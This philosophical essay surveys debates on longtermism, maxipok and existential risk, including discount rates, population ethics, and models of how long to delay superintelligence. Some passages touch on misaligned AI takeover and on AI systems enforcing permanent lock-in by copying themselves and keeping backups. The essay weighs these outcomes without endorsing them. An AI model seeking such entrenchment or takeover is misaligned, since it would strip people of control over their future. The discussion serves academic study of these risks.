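In their main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of causing human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and make authoritarian control permanent, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. If a surviving future without the government is worth 1, forming it has a value of:

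(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

So the world government would reduce the value of the future by 4% overall, yet it would be the right choice under maxipok because it makes catastrophe less likely. With different numbers, the government could be worth having. Removing a 10% risk would justify a 5% loss, and so would removing a 1% risk that would otherwise recur every century for at least six centuries, since the chance of surviving all six would be only about 94%.

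The formula sets the value of every catastrophe to zero, so it leaves out any benefit from making a future controlled by misaligned AI somewhat less bad.

### Why maxipok needs something like Dichotomy

Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb. MacAskill and Assadi test the more precise claim that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long run, any action that is near-best overall must be close to near-best in existential impact. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible benefit might also have to achieve 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

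This would follow from a claim MacAskill and Assadi call *Dichotomy*. According to Dichotomy, almost all possible futures fall into two groups, one with little or no value and the other with very high value, and nothing people do can move a future outside those groups. K_x is then almost equal to K_b, and trajectory impact almost disappears. The inference also requires that people can change the odds of each group, and that differences in value within a group are small compared with the gap between the groups. MacAskill and Assadi grant both assumptions and focus on Dichotomy.

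Dichotomy seems false at first, because a dictator with permanent control of the world could create any society from terrible to excellent, depending on what he wanted. But some philosophical views would make intermediate futures rare.

### Whether good societies converge on the best one

Bostrom told Beckstead in 2013 that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough, while others escape. Similarly, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might eventually achieve 90%, and hardly any would end up in between.

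The possibility of an immortal dictator again makes this hard to believe. He could learn what is good and not care, or refuse to hear moral arguments in case they changed his mind. In a world without a dictator, cultural evolution might push every society in the same direction, but people who understood the pressure could cooperate to resist it.

A better argument for convergence starts from how people spend money as they grow richer. Suppose someone's satisfaction is f(x) + g(y), where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on moral causes. If f(x) is 1,000 × ln(x) and g(y) is y, they will spend 1,000 units on themselves and everything above that on moral causes. Someone with 2,000 units gives away half, while someone with a billion gives away 99.9999%. So people with a galaxy's resources might devote nearly all of them to doing good, even if their wish to do good is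 weak.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that people can also have selfish desires that never run out, such as living as long as possible or collecting galaxies. Rivalry can have the same effect. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive stops caring about more wealth once they are far enough ahead, but a thousand people with that wish could compete forever. Even people who spend everything on morality may be wrong about what is moral and, for example, fill the galaxy with temples to a god who does not exist.

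A commenter on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, thought this reply underestimated how much people would learn from each other. If people want to do whatever is right, and are not committed to a particular cause, pooling their evidence should bring their beliefs about ethics closer together, so they would choose similar futures. This would support maxipok even if they were wrong about ethics, provided the result was still much better than a catastrophe. But the argument applies only to people who want to do what is right and are willing to listen.

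MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures*, published in August 2025, makes a broader case for improving the futures in which humanity survives. One of the essays, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, holds that unless a mostly great future is easy to reach, the most likely route to one is partial agreement about ethics combined with trade or compromise. This route works only under the right conditions. If so, the conditions under which groups bargain could greatly affect how good the future is when humanity survives.

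### Whether value has a low upper bound

If the value of the best possible future is not very high, most futures in which humanity survives could come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy, free lives at any time, war has ended and the Earth is a natural paradise. They can't think of any future good enough to justify trading this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

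*Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), an EA Forum discussion, includes a less extreme version. MacAskill imagined choosing between a similar utopia for certain and a 10% chance of one twenty times the size, with extinction otherwise. If value grows in proportion to size, the gamble has twice the expected value, but he thought taking it would be wrong. He added that views on which each extra person adds less value than the last also have serious problems.

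A bounded version of the total view avoids these gambles. It adds up everyone's wellbeing and then applies a function that always rises but never passes a fixed limit, such as tanh(W/s), where W is total wellbeing and s sets the scale. A future with W = 2s has 96% of the maximum value, and doubling W raises that only to 99.9%. If most surviving futures had at least that much wellbeing, Dichotomy would be roughly true.

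This helps maxipok, though, only if the limit lies in a narrow range. It must be low enough for most surviving futures to come close to it, but high enough that the world is not already close, because survival would then add little further value.

Counting everyone also creates a problem for the bounded view, because the value of helping people today then depends on how well people lived in ancient societies and how many happy aliens exist, which seems irrelevant. If the universe already contains an enormous population, anything humans do changes the total only slightly. The value curve is almost straight over such a small change, so a human future twice as large would again add roughly twice as much value.

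MacAskill and Assadi's main objection concerns very bad futures. They imagine a future in which the whole solar system supports beings in lifelong agony. A new technology would end civilisation painlessly with probability p, and otherwise make this hell ten times larger. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if p is above 90%. (They give the condition as p below 0.1, which would be correct if p were the chance of the larger hell.) Most people readily believe that more agony keeps making things worse, so they may accept a limit on how good a future can be but not on how bad it can be.

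In that case, some very bad futures could be far worse than others, and making one less bad could be worth a great deal. Human survival could also be bad in expectation. There are about 10^22 star systems within reach. If the common-sense utopia is near the upper limit, a universe organised to produce suffering could be over 10^22 times as bad as that utopia is good. A chance of more than about one in 10^22 of such a universe would outweigh all the good that survival could bring, so this version of the bounded view might imply that extinction is better than survival.

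A forum commenter doubted that such futures are likely enough to matter, because beings who preferred death could end their lives. He made an exception for suffering that someone creates as a threat. But such suffering only has to be slightly likely for these futures to matter, and beings under a tyrant's control might not be able to end their lives.

### Whether only the best uses of resources count

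The last defence of Dichotomy is that the best ways of using resources are far better than almost anything else people are likely to do with them. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, for instance, valorium might be a computer designed to produce as much pleasure as possible from each joule of energy. A civilisation that filled the galaxies with valorium would achieve almost all the value possible, while one that filled them with ordinary happy cities might achieve less than a thousandth as much.

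This view doesn't follow from the fact that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. Nearly all arrangements of matter are also not cars, yet General Motors makes cars. The value of the future depends on what future people are likely to make and how valuable those things are.

The evidence about human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky described moments of epileptic bliss in similar terms. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, though a factor of two is far smaller than a factor of a thousand. Research on perception suggests smaller differences, since the felt brightness of a light or loudness of a sound rises roughly with the logarithm of its physical strength, and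 pleasure may do the same. Both patterns could be true. Holding twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, while holding a newborn is vastly better than eating ice cream.

MacAskill and Assadi ask readers to choose between ten years that are always as good as the best moments of their lives and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, with ten years of zero wellbeing otherwise. Most people would probably take the guarantee, which suggests that they don't regard the best possible experience as more than a thousand times better. But they may be unable to imagine such an experience. Humans did not evolve to be as happy as possible, and a being designed for happiness might feel joys that no human has felt. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about whether this objection succeeds.

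### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium is a thousand times better than anything else, different groups might share the universe and only some might produce it. The value of the future would then depend mainly on how much of the universe the valorium-producing groups controlled, which could be anything from none to all of it. MacAskill and Assadi apply the same reasoning against convergence, since some groups might never join the others.

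Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90%, and groups with good values will control half of all resources if it is avoided. Raising their share from 50% to 51% has a trajectory impact of 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009 of the value of the best possible future. Reducing the risk of catastrophe by 1.8 percentage points would achieve as much, since 0.018 × 0.5 is also 0.009. The worse the future is likely to be if we survive, the more an improvement to it is worth compared with an equal gain in the chance of survival.

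A forum commenter argued that division could support maxipok instead. If thousands of groups settled different regions, the good and bad ones would average out, and the total value would be much the same in most futures. The priority would then be to survive until settlement. The argument works if the groups' values vary independently. But an early decision about who may settle space, or which values to teach the AI systems that settle it, could affect thousands of groups in the same way and change the average.

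MacAskill and Assadi also appeal to uncertainty. Someone who gives a 50% chance to Dichotomy and a 50% chance to a view on which futures vary smoothly should expect many futures to lie in the middle.

MacAskill and Assadi acknowledge that this is too quick, because the stakes might be much higher if Dichotomy is true. Someone who thought it unlikely might then still have reason to act as if it were true. Whether the stakes are higher depends on how one compares values across moral theories. Suppose some ordinary difference, such as whether a person stubs their toe, is equally important on all theories. Then a theory on which valorium is a thousand times better than other goods has larger stakes than one on which it is ten times better, and one on which it is ten billion times better would dominate both unless it were correspondingly less likely. They conclude that this way of comparing theories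 gives too much weight to the most extreme ones. They also point out that divided resources would produce intermediate futures even if the extreme theories were right.

### Whether anything short of catastrophe lasts

Someone who rejects Dichotomy could still focus on catastrophe if they think the effects of other changes fade. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher who took part in Tremlett's symposium, thought the effects of attempts to improve values or institutions were much more likely to fade than those of extinction, which is permanent. A reader of Beckstead's 2013 essay illustrated the point with Peter Abelard, a leading twelfth-century thinker whose influence on today's values nobody could have predicted at the time.

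MacAskill and Assadi reply that this century could bring lock-in, in which civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely to leave. They think lock-in is at least as likely as extinction. AI with general human-level abilities could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Unlike human officials, it could make exact copies of itself, store backups in different places, and check its present goals against earlier versions.

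Space settlement could also make an early division of resources permanent. Star systems may be easy to defend because attackers would have to cross enormous distances, and defenders could surround themselves with dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. The first group to settle a system might then keep it, along with the group's values and form of government.

Temporary events could affect which arrangements become permanent. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of a dictator who takes power for ten years and uses the time to secure another twenty. If general AI arrives during those twenty years, he could use it to stay in power forever.

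Mogensen guessed that extinction this century is at least as likely as lock-in, though he said he had not thought about it much. One forum commenter suggested that even perfect copying might not preserve an AI's aims exactly, because an AI with fixed goals would keep learning about the world, and new evidence might change how it understood the concepts in those goals. For example, an AI told to protect "freedom" in 2100 might enforce something quite different a million years later.

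### How defenders of maxipok answer

In his reply to Beckstead, Bostrom agreed that global values and coordination might vary continuously and affect the value of the future to a corresponding degree. But he pointed out that permanent confinement to a radically worse state already counts as an existential catastrophe, so preventing many harmful trajectory changes falls under maxipok. He suggested aiming for a civilisation that people could trust to work through moral uncertainty and find compromises where it remained.

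An EA Forum commenter developed this into a weaker form of Dichotomy. He suggested that most lock-ins with predictable effects would leave civilisation with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had, so they would count as existential catastrophes. On this view, a world government that reduces the future's value by exactly 5% is an unusual case. Permanent authoritarian control would more likely ruin the future, in which case preventing it would already be a priority under maxipok.

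He allowed for exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that does not. Whether maxipok holds then depends on how common such exceptions are, and nobody has good evidence about that. Counting smaller losses as catastrophes would not remove the problem. If losing half of the future's value counted, for instance, maxipok would cover more lock-ins, but it would treat a future with 45% of the possible value as no better than extinction.

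The same commenter objected that the precise version of maxipok is much stronger than Bostrom's rule of thumb, and that MacAskill and Assadi had listed alternatives without showing that these would lead to better decisions. Another commenter said maxipok has a practical advantage, because the United States, China and Russia might agree not to destroy the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

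*Against Maxipok* instead recommends working on "grand challenges", which are events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90%, a decision that cut the risk by 0.09 percentage points would meet this threshold, as would one that made every surviving future 0.1% better. This puts both kinds of improvement on one scale, but estimating a 0.1% change in the quality of the far future is at least as hard as estimating a small change in risk.

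### Survival or quality

A year earlier, during *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), members of the EA Forum had debated whether, at the margin, reducing the chance of "our" extinction is better than increasing the value of futures in which "we" survive. The organisers defined "our" as Earth-originating intelligent life, so "we" would survive even if a misaligned AI killed every human and went on to build a civilisation.

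Fin Moorhouse, who has written with MacAskill, therefore put the chance of extinction this century at well below 1%. Tremlett, who ran the event, thought a world with only unconscious machines should count as extinct. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought that without a well-enforced global ban on superintelligence, there was about a 90% chance that AI would wipe out the biosphere this century. A contributor to the *Discussion Thread* agreed that AI deserved the most attention, but thought nearly all work on it counted as improving futures in which "we" survive. So people who wanted to work on the same problem could vote on opposite sides.

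MacAskill favoured improving the quality of the future partly because so few people work on it. He noted that the US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to cut the risk that they all die by 0.1 percentage points. Hardly anyone would pay to ensure that people use distant galaxies well. Tremlett doubted that a figure meant for small public-safety decisions is much use for judging extinction risk. MacAskill's case depends less on the figure than on the comparison, since most people clearly care more about avoiding their own deaths than about how their distant descendants use space.

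Several participants asked what anyone could do to make the future better. MacAskill answered that work on AI takeover had seemed almost impossible to fund or join a decade earlier, before research and new organisations made it practical. Tyler John, an AI researcher and philanthropic adviser, described trajectory changes as long-term power grabs by people with particular values, though he admitted this was a cynical view. This description applies to attempts to install one's own values more than to proposals that spread power widely or leave decisions open.

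### What changes for the timing of AI

If maxipok is right, a delay in AI that leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged has almost no long-run value. If trajectory impact matters, the same delay could be very good or very bad, depending on who would hold power when advanced AI arrived and what they would make permanent. Because a ten-year delay takes up so little of a long future, even a tiny improvement in the futures where humanity survives would justify it.

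In MacAskill and Assadi's example of a dictator, delay could help or hurt. It might keep general AI out of his hands until he had lost power. But if he came to power during the delay, he might control the technology when it arrived, whereas a democratic government would have controlled it without the delay.

Governments could also postpone particular lock-ins without delaying AI itself. MacAskill and Assadi suggest temporarily banning settlement and resource acquisition in space, and requiring countries to reauthorise major treaties on the rights of digital beings. For example, a treaty that denied legal protection to conscious AI systems would then lapse unless governments renewed it, which would give them a chance to correct the mistake.

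## Which moral assumptions the argument needs

The case for putting the far future first assumes that wellbeing counts equally whenever it occurs, that adding good lives makes the world better, that benefits add up across people, and that future lives will be good on balance. It makes these moral assumptions whether people try to prevent catastrophe or to improve what comes after it. Greaves and MacAskill claim that their version of the case survives many departures from the total view. They say that aversion to risk strengthens it, because the measures they recommend make disasters less likely, and they think much the same is true of giving extra weight to people who are badly off. The assumption they need most is that wellbeing counts equally whenever it occurs.

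### Discounting future wellbeing

A pure discount rate gives wellbeing less weight simply because it comes later. Economists also discount future money because people will probably be richer and so benefit less from an extra dollar, but that is no reason to think their pain will matter less.

Suppose that a successful civilisation would produce value at a steady rate and that people discount it at 1% a year. Value that arrives t years from now then has a weight of e^(−0.01t). Over an endless future these weights add up to 100, so the whole of it is worth only as much as 100 undiscounted years. Starting ten years late costs this share of the total:

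1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

Without discounting, the same delay costs about 10^-8 of a billion-year future. With it, the delay has to raise the chance of success by a factor of e^0.1, or about 10.5%, to break even. A rise from 80% to 89% would be just enough. If the chance of success is already above 90.5%, no ten-year delay can be worthwhile, because even certain success would not make up for the late start. Someone who put the existential risk from AI at 5% would have to reject a delay that removed all of it. (This ignores the value that the world produces while it waits, which would make delay somewhat cheaper.)

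Bostrom wrote in 2003 that his conclusion could accommodate "some degree" of discounting, while Greaves and MacAskill call a zero discount rate "near-essential" and say that even a modest positive rate would defeat their argument. Both can be right, depending on the rate. At 0.01% a year, a ten-year delay reduces the future's total value by about 0.1%, a loss the delay could easily make up for if it made AI much safer. At one part in a million a year, the loss is only 0.001%.

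Most moral philosophers reject pure discounting because when a harm happens seems irrelevant to how bad it is. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today outweighs 20,000 equally bad deaths in a thousand years. By the same reasoning, someone living in 1026 should have cared more about one neighbour's death than about 20,000 deaths today.

Economists are more divided. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey in which 38% of academic economists with expertise in discounting agreed with a zero rate. Those who favour a positive rate often object that a zero rate is too demanding, because people today might have to save most of their income for far more numerous descendants. Many also think that governments should follow the preferences citizens show when they save and borrow. But a limit on how much morality can require would meet the first objection without making later lives matter less. And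 people's impatience about their own income is weak evidence of how much a stranger's life in the year 3000 matters.

In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener argues that discounting is either unwarranted or too weak to block longtermism. He argues instead that we have reason to care less about far-future people because caring about them as much as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. He thinks this undermines at least the strongest versions of longtermism, but that we should probably still do much more for the far future than we do now.

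Favouring people alive today has a much smaller effect than discounting if the extra weight does not compound each year. Even if one living person counted for as much as a thousand future people, the main estimate of 10^24 future lives would still be equivalent to 10^21 present lives. On the restricted estimate of 10^14, future people would count for about twelve times as much as everyone now alive.

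Uncertainty about the right discount rate also gives the long run more weight. Suppose someone is 99% confident that the rate is 1% and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is zero. If the future would last a billion years, the zero rate contributes ten million years' worth of value to their expected total, and the 1% rate contributes 99 years' worth. A ten-year delay then reduces that total by about one part in a million. But this calculation lets the moral theory with the largest stakes dominate, and MacAskill and Assadi thought this method of comparing theories gave too much influence to extreme views.

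### Whether adding good lives makes the world better

On the total view, extinction would be terrible mainly because so many good lives would never begin. Greaves and MacAskill accept that if preventing extinction were the only way to help the far future, strong longtermism might depend on this controversial view. They answer that AI takeover is different, because a misaligned AI might settle the stars with an enormous workforce of conscious AIs. The future population would then be vast with or without a takeover, and people today could affect how well its members lived. On most moral theories, it is good to improve the lives of a population whose size is roughly fixed.

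This answer applies to only some AI catastrophes. If an AI killed everyone and then broke down, or filled the galaxies with machines that felt nothing, the choice would again be between many lives and none. Anyone who rejects the total view therefore has to ask both how likely a takeover is and what kind of world it would leave behind.

One alternative to the total view is *neutrality*, the view that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. The philosopher Kieran Setiya wrote in 2022 that if neutrality is right, longtermist calculations "rest on a mistake". Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, replies that neutrality also has surprising long-term implications.

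Steele follows the philosopher John Broome in holding that the world with the extra person and the world without them are incomparable. The two worlds cannot be equal in value, because a world where the extra person has a wellbeing of 5 is better than one where they have 4, and so these cannot both be equal to the world where the person doesn't exist.

Now suppose that two people have wellbeing of 3 and 4. Adding a third person at 1 is neutral. Changing everyone's wellbeing to 3 is then an improvement, since it raises the total from 8 to 9 and makes wellbeing equal. The final world therefore can't be worse than the first. If it were, the middle world, which is worse than the final one, would also be worse than the first, and adding the third person wouldn't have been neutral. Yet one of the original two people has fallen from 4 to 3, and the only gain is the existence of a third person, which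 was supposed to be neutral.

In the same way, benefits to existing people can fail to make an outcome better. World peace followed by a long and happy future might be merely incomparable with extinction, even though everyone alive would be far better off with peace. Steele finds this implication the most disturbing. A supporter of neutrality might hope to conclude that AI risk matters about as much as common sense suggests, but could end up unable to say whether to delay AI.

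Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, argues more generally that anyone who would reject longtermism even if we had promising ways to help vast numbers of future people must accept severe theoretical problems. He suspects that accepting longtermism would bring less severe ones. He thinks critics would do better to dispute the facts, such as whether we have such ways to help.

*Critical-level* views, as *Population Ethics* defines them, add up wellbeing as the total view does, but first subtract a baseline from each life. If the baseline is 2, a life at 5 adds 3 and a life at 1 subtracts 1. A long future still has enormous value if most lives are comfortably above the baseline. The baseline also reduces the value of the whole future and the value lost by starting late by the same proportion, so it does not change how much delay is worth accepting for a given reduction in risk.

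The *average view* ranks outcomes by average wellbeing, so extinction might be no loss if later people would have been only as well off as earlier ones. But *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* shows that this view behaves like a critical-level view when our choices leave a large enough population unaffected. If N unaffected individuals have an average wellbeing of a, adding n people at level w raises the overall average by:

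n × (w − a) / (N + n)

When N is much larger than n, this is almost proportional to n × (w − a), the value that a critical-level view with a baseline of a would assign. The paper argues that real background populations may be large enough for this to matter in practice. But for a future of 10^24 lives, the background population would have to be much larger than 10^24 for the two views to match closely.

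### What delay costs people already alive

Person-affecting views leave out almost everyone in the far future, because who exists then depends on what we choose now. A ten-year pause in AI would change when people met and had children, so different people would be born, and after enough generations hardly anyone would exist both with the pause and without it. Greaves and MacAskill reply that "wide" person-affecting views can still compare the two populations, by matching each person in one with somebody in the other. They find views that don't allow this comparison implausible.

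In 2003, Bostrom considered what a utilitarian should do if they don't count the loss of possible future lives. If nobody then alive would live to benefit from space settlement, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people on Earth, which he thought was a disaster on a similar scale to world poverty and disease. But he also thought it overconfident to give less than a 1% chance to breakthroughs that would let some of them live for perhaps billions of subjective years. With so much to gain from those breakthroughs, such a utilitarian has to balance speed with safety.

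Bostrom put numbers on this balance in 2026. He assumes that people now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Let x be the probability that launching it immediately kills everyone. Launching then raises average life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Bostrom calculates that developing superintelligence would raise life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone is below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. But the mild risk aversion he takes from health economics research lowers the 97% threshold only to about 93%.

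This model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Launching at a 20% risk of death could be much better than never launching, but still worse than waiting a few years and launching at a 10% risk. Bostrom therefore adds a model in which safety research gradually reduces the risk while people go on dying at the usual rate. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay under his formula is about eight months.

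The table applies the same falling risk to the total view. The rows for that view assume that value arrives at a steady rate after a successful launch and that no other existential risk builds up in the meantime. Where they don't discount the future, they assume it lasts a billion years.

| Whose wellbeing counts | Best wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now (Bostrom's formula) | None | 8 months | 9 years |
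| Everyone, with a 1% discount rate | None | 8 years | 17 years |
| Everyone, without discounting | 147 years | 160 years | 169 years |

Safety research would not keep cutting the risk by a tenth every year for a century and a half, and other dangers would accumulate, so the last row is not a recommendation. But people who agree completely about the risk from AI could still disagree by more than a century about when to launch it.

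On the person-affecting view, giving priority to the worst-off supports an even shorter wait. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor generally have less to lose from a gamble on superintelligence, and the old and ill also have less time to wait for better odds.

These results do not affect the impersonal argument of 2003. In a footnote, Bostrom still credits the earlier paper with showing that very long delays can in theory be best from an impersonal standpoint if they reduce existential risk.

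### Whether benefits add up across people

Bostrom's 2003 argument also assumes that one person's welfare does not count for less because many other people are doing well. He allows some exceptions, such as diversity, which might be valuable but grow more slowly as the population rises. His conclusion holds as long as a significant part of what is good keeps adding up rather than approaching a low fixed limit.

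Some philosophers accept that such sums measure how good an outcome is, but deny that the sums determine what we ought to do. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, gives the example of Lisa, who has a million dollars to spend on medical treatment. She can save one person's life now, or set up a foundation that will treat minor ailments in at least a million people over hundreds of years.

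On a fully aggregative view, enough minor ailments outweigh a death. On a non-aggregative view, Lisa should meet the strongest individual claim, so she should save the life no matter how many people the foundation would treat. A partially aggregative view lets her add up harms only if they are similar enough in seriousness, so ten severe disabilities might outweigh a death, but no number of headaches could.

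Partial aggregation can weaken the case for preventing an existential catastrophe, even though a catastrophe would harm people far more than a headache would, because any one policy changes the risk only slightly. If a policy cuts the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, each future person gains at most a one-in-a-million chance of a better life, while a patient with severe malaria might gain a very good chance of surviving. Curran argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that if we doubt aggregation, far-future people have only extremely weak claims to our help. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran also finds longtermism largely incompatible with contractualism, the view that we must be able to justify our actions to each individual.

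Heikkinen concludes that longtermists should argue against partially aggregative views instead of trying to accommodate them, and acknowledges that these views have severe problems with risk and repeated choices. Many philosophers accept partial aggregation, so having to argue against it limits Greaves and MacAskill's claim that their case is robust.

Doubts about aggregation do not clearly favour building AI quickly. Everyone alive has some claim against a company that exposes them to a risk of death by rushing to launch superintelligence. But a cancer patient who will die unless AI soon produces a cure may have a stronger claim against delay than any healthy person has against a 1% risk of dying.

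### If the future is bad on balance

On the total view, the case for preventing extinction requires the expected sum of future wellbeing to be positive, though some future lives may be bad. If the sum is negative, preventing extinction does harm in expectation, and leaving the stars unused for longer is better than using them sooner.

Greaves and MacAskill answer that work on AI safety could still be worthwhile, because it can improve a long-lasting civilisation whether or not that civilisation is better than nothing. Let H be the value of a future under human control and M the value of one under misaligned AI. Cutting the chance of takeover by r, so that humans keep control instead, is worth:

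r × (H − M)

If H is −1 and M is −3, cutting the chance of takeover by one percentage point is worth 0.02. But if the AI would leave a universe without conscious beings, M is zero and the same cut is worth −0.01. So their answer works for takeovers that would cause more suffering than humans would, but not for those that would leave no conscious beings.

Some people think the worst suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. A very large future would probably contain some suffering of this kind, so on this view extinction might seem preferable. Mogensen raises this objection, and Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* replies that such a principle is only one part of a theory of value. People can combine it with other principles, so it need not make extinction desirable overall.

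Someone who expects a bad future could also support delay because it might raise H, the expected value of a human-controlled future. If ten more years allowed governments to agree on protections for digital minds, and this raised H from −1 to 1, preventing extinction would become worthwhile.

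## How long a rescued future would have to last

Preventing a catastrophe is worth less if another one is likely to follow soon. Bostrom's estimate that one percentage point of risk is worth ten million years of delay holds for a future of about a billion years, but a civilisation that survives AI could still destroy itself a few centuries later. Thorstad (2023) bases an objection on this possibility in *High risk, low reward*. He accepts the total view and expected-value reasoning for the sake of argument, and concludes that persistently high existential risk weakens the case for reducing it.

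### Why a safe century adds at most one century of value

Thorstad starts with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century that humanity survives has a value of v, each carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

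v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + ...] = v × (1 − r) / r

If the risk is 20% per century, close to Ord's estimate of one in six for this century, the whole future is worth only 4v. If the risk is 0.1%, the future is worth 999v.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f but can't change the risk in later centuries. Their chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v × (1 − r) / r for everything afterwards, which comes to v / r. So the value of the cut is:

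f × r × v / r = f × v

The same proportional cut in risk is worth the same amount however high the risk is to begin with. Halving the risk is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and removing it altogether is worth one century. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is shorter by the same factor.

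A cut of a given number of percentage points is worth less when the starting risk is higher. Lowering a 20% risk to 19% removes a twentieth of it (f = 0.05) and adds five years of value, while lowering a 2% risk to 1% removes half of it (f = 0.5) and adds fifty years.

### What a delay is worth if the danger never passes

On these assumptions, only short delays are worth accepting. Suppose that AI, if it went well, would double the value of every later year. With a constant risk of 20%, a cut of one percentage point is worth five years at the doubled level, or ten years at today's level. Each year of delay loses the equivalent of one year at today's level, so a delay of about ten years would cancel the gain. The break-even delay would be about thirty years if AI made life only a fifth better, and about five if it made life a thousand times better.

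Thorstad posted an earlier version of his argument, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, on the EA Forum in 2022. A commenter objected that the present century may have less than a billionth of the value that later centuries could reach. If so, even a small chance of one more century that valuable could be worth more than a great deal of work on malaria. But this does not justify a longer delay in AI development, because the delay would postpone those same centuries.

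Thorstad also considers steady growth. If the value of a century rises in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20% and 50v when it is 0.2%. If value rises with the square of that number, the same cut is worth 4.5v and 49,950v. Growth can therefore make the gain very large, but only when the risk is already low. Without growth, even a 10% cut in the risk of every century is worth only about 0.56v if that risk starts at 20%.

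### How far risk would have to fall

The *time of perils* hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries, including this one, and the risk afterwards is s per century. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v × (1 − s) / s

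The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous period, and it cannot exceed one century's value. The part after it is the gain from a better chance of reaching the safe period, and it can be very large. The table gives Thorstad's results for a 10% cut in risk when the dangerous period carries a 20% risk per century.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
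|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

(One sentence in *High risk, low reward* gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula gives 16.)

The formula can also reproduce Bostrom's exchange rate. If the danger ends with this century and the later risk is one in ten million per century, the safe period lasts a billion years on average. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is then worth 100,000 centuries, or ten million years. This requires the risk to fall from 20% to about a two-millionth of that level and stay there.

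A much smaller fall in the risk per century would be enough to justify a delay of a few decades. If the risk dropped to 1% per century after this one, each percentage point cut from the chance of catastrophe now would add about a hundred years to the expected future. If it dropped to 0.1%, each point would add about a thousand. So someone could reject the astronomical figures and still accept a twenty-year delay in AI that made catastrophe one percentage point less likely.

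Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that Bostrom makes the necessary fall in risk sound tiny. Bostrom multiplied a 10^-8 reduction in risk by the 10^16 lives that the Earth could support over a billion years. But even a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long requires an average risk of no more than about two in a million per century. If the present generation runs a one-in-ten risk, 100,000 later generations would have to run none to bring the average down to one in a million. People today can't make their descendants do that, but if the risk is going to fall for other reasons, a small cut now is enough.

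Reducing one danger also leaves the others in place. Thorstad illustrates this with an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of what a $250 billion biosecurity programme would achieve if it cut biological risk by 1%. In the most favourable case, each extra year of life would cost about 13 cents. If total existential risk were 20% per century, each year would cost $50, or $250 if the programme lowered biological risk only in this century. Thorstad puts the best global health work at about $100 per year of life. A delay that made only AI safer would similarly lose value if other dangers stayed high.

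### Wisdom, wealth and space

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom. Ord hopes humanity will mature and acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains why humanity should mature soon or why this would reduce risk by so much. He points out that several countries each have at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting the world would multiply the number of people their governments had to protect by at most twenty, which is far less than the factor by which risk must fall. But he considers only how much a united government would care about the danger. Such a government would also have no rivals to race against, which could matter more for AI.

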